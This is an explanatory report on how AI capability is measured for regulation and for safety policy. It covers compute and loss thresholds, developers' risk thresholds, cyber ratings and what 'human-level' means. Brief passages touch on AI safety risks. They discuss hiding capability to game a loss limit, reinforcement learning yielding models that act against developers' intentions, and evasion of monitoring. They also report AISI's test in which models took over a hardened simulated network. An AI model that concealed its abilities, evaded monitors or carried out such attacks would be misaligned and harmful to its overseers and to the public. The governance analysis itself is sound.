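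The objection is stronger when nobody knows what the tasks will be. A school authority buying one assistant for thousands of teachers can't list everything they will ask of it, and a law aimed at "the most capable models" doesn't name any tasks. The authority can get rough weights for different tasks by surveying teachers and testing a sample of their requests. Lawmakers have to choose weights themselves, name the abilities that worry them, or use something easier to measure than capability.

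## Can training compute or training loss stand in for capability?

A law aimed at "the most capable models" needs a way to identify them, and lawmakers who can't decide how to weigh the tests may prefer a measure that involves no tests. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed also using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Either measure could rank all models because it gives each one a single number, but the ranking is useful to a regulator only if it predicts what the finished systems can do.

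Much of the appeal of training compute and training loss is that they are available early. By the time evaluators have test scores, the developer has finished the model and may already be using it internally. Developers know the compute even earlier than the loss, because they have to reserve chips months ahead. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act relies on this early knowledge of compute, noting that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the legal threshold.

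### Compute thresholds in law

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of compute:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one. Training at this scale takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

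| Law | Threshold | Who has duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The model's provider | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The developer, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold, but its training compute was little more than a third of the threshold in California and New York. Providers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The larger companies must also publish a safety framework. New York's law is similar, and Illinois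 has passed a frontier-AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These totals cover more than pretraining. California's definition adds the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on tasks with rewards for success) and other material changes. The EU preamble also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data.

### "High-impact capabilities"

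The EU AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

The definition assumes that models can be ordered, since otherwise none would be the most advanced. It also leaves open what counts as matching them. Suppose the most advanced models are Ash, which is better at mathematics and coding, and Cedar, which is better at office work. Neither would qualify if a model had to match both at everything. If matching one of them at one thing were enough, a model as good as Ash at mathematics would qualify even if it were hopeless at everything else. Comparing overall scores avoids both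 results, but requires deciding how much weight to give each ability. The definition gives no weights, and neither does the Act's list of criteria for the European Commission to use when it designates a model itself, which includes benchmarks, size, compute and number of users.

Regulators avoid this problem in most cases by presuming high-impact capabilities from compute, but the presumption can come to cover models that don't meet the definition. The "most advanced" models keep improving, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, and they could not all have matched the best models of their time overall.

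The vague definition may do little harm in practice. Lawmakers wanted to cover a leading group of models, and a partial order can identify such a group without ranking its members. The provider of a model above the threshold can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

### Why equal compute doesn't mean equal capability

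More compute tends to produce better models, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' equal-practice experiment. But developers have found several ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute. The table illustrates some of them with scores that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own models and Llama. The scores are from MMLU, the 57-subject test, and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

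| Model | Pretraining operations | MMLU | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 88.6% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 90.8% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama, matched it on MMLU and beat it at mathematics with less than a tenth of the training operations, partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a fixed compute threshold would miss increasingly capable models.

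DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning. This took about 5% as much chip time as training V3, yet R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME. It gained only two points on MMLU and lost four on a test of Chinese factual questions, some of which it refused to answer because of its safety training. The pattern of scores therefore changed far more than the small increase in total compute would suggest. R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1 at mathematics, and its pretraining compute was a third of the EU threshold.

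Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its larger model, R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME math exam, while applying reinforcement learning directly to the same base model reached only 47%. The distilled model benefited from R1's training, but a rule that counts only the operations used to train the distilled model would leave that out. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

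Training compute excludes the computation a model does when it is used, which can greatly raise its score, as Claude Opus 5.5's results at different effort settings show.

By 2026 these methods had moved some leading models below the American thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

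California would not classify a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations as a "frontier model", even if it were the best in the world, so Anthropic would not have to publish the report the law requires for such models. The company would still have its other duties under that law if it had trained any model above the threshold. The EU threshold would cover this model, but perhaps not every Claude model. Many used far less than 10^26 operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

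### A cheap first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, had already criticized compute thresholds before these figures appeared. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, and to gains from better data and from extra computation when a model is used. She concluded that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Among other changes, she recommended thresholds that move over time and an index that combines compute with other measures. The Claude figures support her main point, though an index would bring back the problem of how to weight its parts.

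Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use of thresholds the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not be the only basis for choosing a model's safeguards. They proposed it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Compute is easy to calculate and available early, and using it this way spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

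Many false alarms are acceptable if the burden of examining the flagged models is small compared with the harm from missing a dangerous one. This favors a low threshold, so the EU's is better in this respect than the American ones. The EU Act also lets providers contest the presumption for models above the threshold and lets the Commission designate models below it. California has no comparable way to add a single model below its threshold, but SB 53 provides for an annual review of its definitions from 2027.

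Compute may be harder for outsiders to verify than is sometimes claimed. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, so regulators would need access to company records or data centers to check the figures. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both points suggest that monitoring a company's total computing capacity may be more useful than estimating the compute used for each model.

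### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Loss has an advantage over compute because it measures a result of training. If a better algorithm produces a better predictor with the same compute, the loss is lower.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. The evaluator gives the model the start of a text, records the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next, and repeats this for every token. The evaluator then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. That average is the loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it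 were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure. He argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a good predictor can give likely text a short code. At a loss of 0.69, a model could store each token in one bit on average. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better compression, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

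*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet.

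He also published OpenAI's figures, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as four to ten times and reports that measures of capability did not speed up to the same extent.

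Loss and capability had already diverged in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that period, mostly through later training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss therefore understated progress before 2026 and may exaggerate the acceleration since.

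The two measures could still rank pretrained models in the same order, because equal falls in loss need not represent equal gains in capability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A fall from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only a tenth if it were 0.2.

Some of the acceleration may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out sample is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Because the sample is code, a developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without improving the model's predictions of legal or medical text.

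### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and each company has its own. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 90 for each. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second's divides it into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model then appears to have reached the level where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

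Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, and OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment isn't hard. But companies also measure loss on different text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that each company uses its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not the levels. A shared limit would need a shared set of text that no developer had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily.

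Whoever chose the text would also be choosing weights. Here are two invented models and their losses on two kinds of text.

| Model | Code | Legal documents | Half of each | 90% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Willow | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

Willow predicts better on an even mixture, and Rowan predicts better if code makes up more than two-thirds of the tokens. Using an average loss avoids disagreements about how to score office work or mathematics, but the choice of text can change the ranking, just as the choice of tests can.

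### Gaming the measure

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, whereas benchmarks give them a reason to make their models look more capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z.

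An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but smaller changes could be enough. If a developer made a model assign 1% of tokens a probability 150 times too low, its loss would rise by about 0.05, nearly twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give models extra training to bring out any hidden ability. They admit that some cases would be ambiguous, such as a company that switches to a different training objective for honest reasons. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it on a particular set of text.

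### Later training

Pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The loss values in this comparison are approximate.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

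A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Radar Digital reports the same pattern among Anthropic's models, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. Radar Digital cautions that evaluators used different set-ups for some of the index scores. This could explain a gap of a few points, but is unlikely to explain the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

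A lower loss may still make later training more productive, as it generally did for the fairly small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Loss may therefore be a fair guide to how much a model could gain from later training, but some developers do more of it than others.

### Kaplan's counter-proposal

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. But he objects to basing a limit on loss. He argues that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning and is easy to game, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training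 environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He proposes tracking loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures could also support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under his proposal, a company that trains a model capable enough to advance the frontier would wait for a period before using it to develop stronger AI.

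Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements" and acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, so the two disagree less than they might appear to in their exchange. Both work for companies that a limit would affect. OpenAI's loss had been falling quickly, and Anthropic's preferred measures include an index it calculates itself.

Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on loss, though they prefer other ways to slow development. They accept that it would be incomplete and expect developers to amend it as problems appear. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, and could then advance very quickly if it were lifted or broken. They also think existing pretrained models might already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a model could become very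 dangerous without any change in its loss.

### Unusual strengths

A single measure taken during training can at best show a model's general level. In Kearns' study, a model's size explained just under half of the variation in the general factor, a correlation of about 0.7. If compute predicts that factor equally well, and a particular ability has a loading of 0.89 on it, compute would correlate with that ability at about 0.62 and explain 39% of the differences in it between systems.

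Even a perfect measure of the general factor would leave 21% of the variation in that ability unexplained. If the unexplained part follows a bell curve, about one system in 40 would be at least 0.9 standard deviations better at that ability than its general level predicts. Across twelve such abilities with independent unexplained parts, about a quarter of systems would beat the prediction by that much on at least one. Neither compute nor loss can show which systems or abilities these are.

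Compute thresholds can miss small models that are dangerous in a particular field. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold for one kind of specialized model. Developers had to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. The order included this lower threshold only because officials had already decided that biology was a field to worry about. It would not have caught a small general model trained to be unusually good at biology, unless biological sequences made up most of the training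 data.

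## How do capability-triggered safeguards treat uneven systems?

Leading AI developers' own safety policies treat dangerous abilities separately instead of relying on one measure of size or general capability. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability in a named area of risk at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A system that is mediocre at most things but very good at cyberattacks can still cross a cyber threshold. However, developers still compare models' overall capability when they decide which ones to test, and when they argue that a new model is safe because an earlier one was.

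### Three companies' thresholds

| Policy | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |

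Most of the thresholds describe what people could do with a system, not a score it must reach. The lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one covers systems that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The misalignment threshold depends partly on how a system is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and give wide access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one organization but not in another.

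OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The companies differ in how firmly they commit. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

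All three policies share a simple logic:

apply safeguards if biology ≥ its threshold, or cyber ≥ its threshold, or AI research ≥ its threshold

This rule compares each ability with a fixed level, so it needs an order only within each area, and nobody has to decide how many points in biology are worth one in cybersecurity. If two systems are incomparable, one may need safeguards against biological misuse and the other against cyberattacks, and neither requirement depends on which system is more capable overall. The rule also agrees with dominance, because a system that is at least as good as another in every area triggers every safeguard that the other does.

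Anthropic adopted this approach gradually. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a single scale with safeguards for each level. In October 2024 it redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, to match them to specific abilities instead of "broad model categories". Five months later it dropped a promise to define the tests for each next level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

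The drawback of this approach is that an ability without a threshold triggers no safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's each have one.

### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

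OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks higher on the Intelligence Index, and Kan and colleagues called Astra bad at software engineering, but neither fact affects the rating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published independent evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to take control of the research section of a simulated company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

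| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The test resembles the second part of OpenAI's definition, since the models received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it. But the network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main differences. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, one of Windows' password protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, which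 is right for measuring ability but doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the success rates can't show which is better at cyberattacks, though GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. A threshold rule can be applied without ranking them, because both models need the stronger safeguards if both are above the threshold.

As one safeguard, OpenAI trained its Astra models to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving such help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The thresholds may also change. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

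### Deciding when to test again

Thorough testing is slow, and developers release many models. Anthropic originally repeated its full assessment after every three months of improvements, but found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Developers therefore look for a quick way to tell whether a new model needs a full assessment.

In October 2024 Anthropic decided to run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after improvements from later training had accumulated for six months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Under its first framework, from the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of progress in fine-tuning.

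These rules reintroduce a single scale into a policy built on separate ones. If a developer doubles effective compute and adds a large collection of biology data, the model stays well below the fourfold trigger, yet its ability in biology may have risen far more than its general ability. The time limits help, but the developer could use or release the model before reaching them.

Anthropic's current policy has a looser version of the same problem. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it adds a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed. A model with a modest general score and a large advance in biology would need a separate analysis if that phrase means more capable in any relevant area, but might not if it means more capable overall. The policy's rule for models that Anthropic uses only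 internally is clearer, because it compares the models' risks instead of their capability.

A better trigger would be a short test in each area of risk, followed by a full assessment of any area where the new model does noticeably better. This takes more work than checking one number, but much less than running every full assessment on every model.

### Measuring the pace of AI progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated research, deliberately uses an overall measure. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI is plausibly a major cause of a doubling in the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much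 help from AI.

The policy illustrates this with effective compute. If developers normally achieve a ninefold increase in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

This test depends on the distances between scores, not just their order. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 130 on an index. The yearly gain has doubled, from 10 points to 20. Another index could rank the three models in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, which would show no acceleration. Lewis's objection that no existing index has meaningful intervals therefore applies to this threshold.

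In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its internal version of the ECI to check whether progress had sped up. The trend had become steeper, but Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The index could not show why scores were rising faster, so Anthropic had to rely on what it knew about its own research.

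An overall index makes more sense here than for biology or cyber, because the worry is the speed of AI progress as a whole. But an average can hide the early stages of a speedup. If ten equally weighted abilities each gain 10 points a year, and the gain in AI research then doubles to 20, the average gain rises only from 10 to 11. The other part of the threshold, about replacing researchers, is a more direct check on AI research ability.

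The index could also miss a large contribution from AI if progress from other sources slowed at the same time. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that such a case would not count as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### "No more capable than the last one"

Developers can also save effort by arguing that a new model's risks should be acceptable because it is no more capable than an earlier model they tested and found acceptably safe. This argument is persuasive if capability is a single quantity, but it can fail for uneven systems.

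In an invented example, a developer has fully tested one model, Maple, and wants to release another, Alder. The capability index is a plain average of four tests. The developer applies cyber safeguards to any model that scores 50 or more on the cyber test.

| System | Mathematics | Office work | Biology | Cyber | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple (tested) | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Alder (new) | 70 | 58 | 45 | 55 | 57 |

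Alder is above the cyber threshold and Maple is below it. Under the argument, Alder would still be cleared without further tests because its index is three points lower than Maple's. Alder's weaker mathematics and office work lowered its index without making it safer.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, rated below GPT-5.6 Sol on the office-work test GDPval-AA v2 but was far better at cyberattacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. A developer who relied on the office-work test would have concluded that Astra needed no new cyber assessment. OpenAI instead tested cyber ability directly.

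We can use the earlier statistical model to estimate how often an index would mislead in this way. We assume that ability in each of three risk areas has a loading of 0.89 on the general factor, and that the index measures that factor perfectly. For two randomly chosen systems, the one with the lower index will be better in at least one area about 33% of the time. If its index is only half a standard deviation lower, this rises to 57%. Dangerous abilities may follow the general factor less closely than ordinary benchmarks do, which would make reversals more common.

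A reversal matters only if it takes the new model over a threshold. If Maple had scored 10 on the cyber test instead of 40, Alder would have needed a 40-point advantage to reach 50, which is unlikely for a model with a lower index. So the argument is much safer when the earlier model was far below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in compute for a similar reason, but the company removed it in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

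The argument also depends on why the developer cleared the earlier model. If that model had dangerous abilities and was acceptable only because of strong safeguards, a slightly weaker model without those safeguards could be more dangerous.

### Comparing only the relevant abilities

We can repair the argument by comparing the models on the abilities relevant to each risk instead of on the index. A developer can reuse the earlier model's cyber assessment if that model did at least as well as the new one on every relevant cyber test, and the same goes for biology. Maple scored higher than Alder in biology, so the developer can skip the full biology assessment and spend its time on cyber. Mathematics and office work matter only where they help with an attack.

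The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a similar rule. The Code requires independent external evaluations but lets developers skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model's scores on all relevant benchmarks for each risk must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of harm, or greater risk from other differences between the models, such as weaker safeguards.

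The word "all" makes this a dominance test, so a large deficit on one benchmark can't offset a lead on another. Alder would pass for biology but fail for cyber.

The rule needs a margin of error because scores are noisy. If two equally capable models take five cyber benchmarks with independent errors, the new model will score no higher than the old one on any of the five only about 3% of the time. If the rule ignores leads of up to two standard errors, the new model will pass 89% of the time. But a model that is truly better by one standard error on every benchmark would then pass 42% of the time, so the margin has to be small compared with any difference that could matter.

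Small increases could add up if developers compared each model with the one before it. The Code limits this by requiring that the reference model either went through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. This means a model that passed only by comparison can't be the reference for the next one.

Saturated benchmarks are a more serious weakness. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. If Astra were the reference model, no future model could score higher on that benchmark, however dangerous the new model was. Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, so a stronger model could still score higher on that version. A comparison like the Code's needs benchmarks on which the reference model scores well below the maximum.

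Developers may also group models without such a rule. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its main case about misalignment for two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, and covers the others in a separate section of about a page. Anthropic's policy allows the company to analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Showing that the other models are no more capable on any ability relevant to misalignment would be a good justification, but showing only that they have lower general scores would not.

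### Several skills in one area

Setting a separate threshold for each domain may not avoid the problem of weighting different skills. Cyber capability, for example, includes finding flaws, exploiting them and managing a long attack, and a model may be better at some of these than at others. If evaluators average these skills into one cyber score, they still have to choose weights.

GPT-6 Astra's results show that cyber skills can improve at different rates. Its success rate on Irregular's 226 challenges rose from 15% to 38%, while its result on another cyber skill barely changed, from 51% to 52%. An equally weighted average of the two would rise by only 12 points, and a developer who tested only the second skill would have seen almost no progress.

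The problem is smaller within one area than across all abilities, because related skills tend to rise together. In the study of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks described earlier, one component explained 95% of the variance, which implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.95. If twelve tests correlate that closely, one of two randomly chosen systems will beat the other on all twelve about 71% of the time, compared with 42% at a correlation of 0.79. Ranking systems only when one beats the other on every test could therefore settle many more comparisons within one area than across all abilities, although ten models are too few to be confident about the correlation.

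Thresholds can also avoid weights by describing a complete task. To break into AISI's network, a model has to combine all the skills the attack requires, and the task determines how much each one matters. OpenAI's Critical definition can be met in either of two ways, so a model that excels at one doesn't get a lower rating for being poor at the other.

But a model's success at a complete task depends on how much help it gets. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a model must succeed at each.

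| System | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole attack | With an expert handling stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 81% |
| Spruce | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% | 25% |

Spruce is more dangerous on its own, but Juniper is much more dangerous when used by someone who can supply the skill it lacks. Testing the models on the whole attack without help would not reveal Juniper's greater danger. Software can supply missing skills too. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which only Claude Mythos completed an attack on a live network. Cheap software that guided the models then closed the gap. If a developer had cleared a model because it ranked below Mythos in the original test, that software would have undermined the decision.

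Evaluators therefore need results for separate skills as well as for complete attacks, and they need to compare the new model with one earlier model at a time. Suppose one cleared model finds flaws 90% of the time but exploits them only 20% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. Each would complete an attack about 18% of the time. A new model that does both 85% of the time would score below the best earlier model in each skill, yet it would complete an attack about 72% of the time. Neither earlier model matches or beats it in both skills, so under the repaired argument it would correctly get a full assessment.

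## When can an AI system be called human-level?

Calling an AI system "human-level" compares it with people instead of with an earlier model, and uneven abilities cause the same trouble. A system can be far better than a person at mathematics and worse at running a project. Whether it has reached that person's level depends on what the speaker means, which is usually one of four things:

- The system is at least as good as a given person at every task.
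- It is at least as good as that person on average.
- It is at least as good at most paid work.
- It reaches a set level in each of several abilities.

### One profile, four verdicts

Poplar is an invented AI system, and Anna and Ben are invented people. The last column of the table shows the share of employers' spending that goes to work that depends mainly on each ability.

| Ability | Poplar | Anna | Ben | Share of paid work |
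|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 50 | 30 | 5% |
| Coding | 90 | 40 | 20 | 10% |
| Writing | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20% |
| Managing projects | 45 | 65 | 45 | 45% |
| Interpreting images | 60 | 80 | 55 | 20% |

Whether Poplar has reached Anna's level depends on the meaning.

| Meaning | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | No | Anna is better at managing projects and interpreting images |
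| On average | Yes | Poplar averages 74 and Anna 61 |
| Most paid work | No | Poplar is as good as Anna at only 35% of it |
| At least 40 in each ability | Yes | Poplar's lowest score is 45 |

Only the first meaning doesn't require choosing weights or levels. If we weight the average by the shares of paid work, Anna moves ahead by about 66 to 62. If we raise the required level from 40 to 50, Poplar fails because of its project management score, and Anna fails because she scores only 40 at coding.

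### Which people?

Poplar dominates Ben, so it is human-level in the strictest sense if Ben is the human it is compared with. A claim that a system is human-level therefore has to name a person, a group or a tier, such as experts in a field.

People's abilities are uneven too, as the correlations between their test scores show. Ilić and Gignac put the typical correlation at 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose we measure ten abilities that all correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve. The share of people above the median in all ten is 1/11, or about 9%, by the same reasoning that gave 2/(k + 1) for dominance. Most people would therefore fail a rule that required a system to reach the human median in every ability to count as human-level. About 40% of people are in the bottom tenth in at least one ability.

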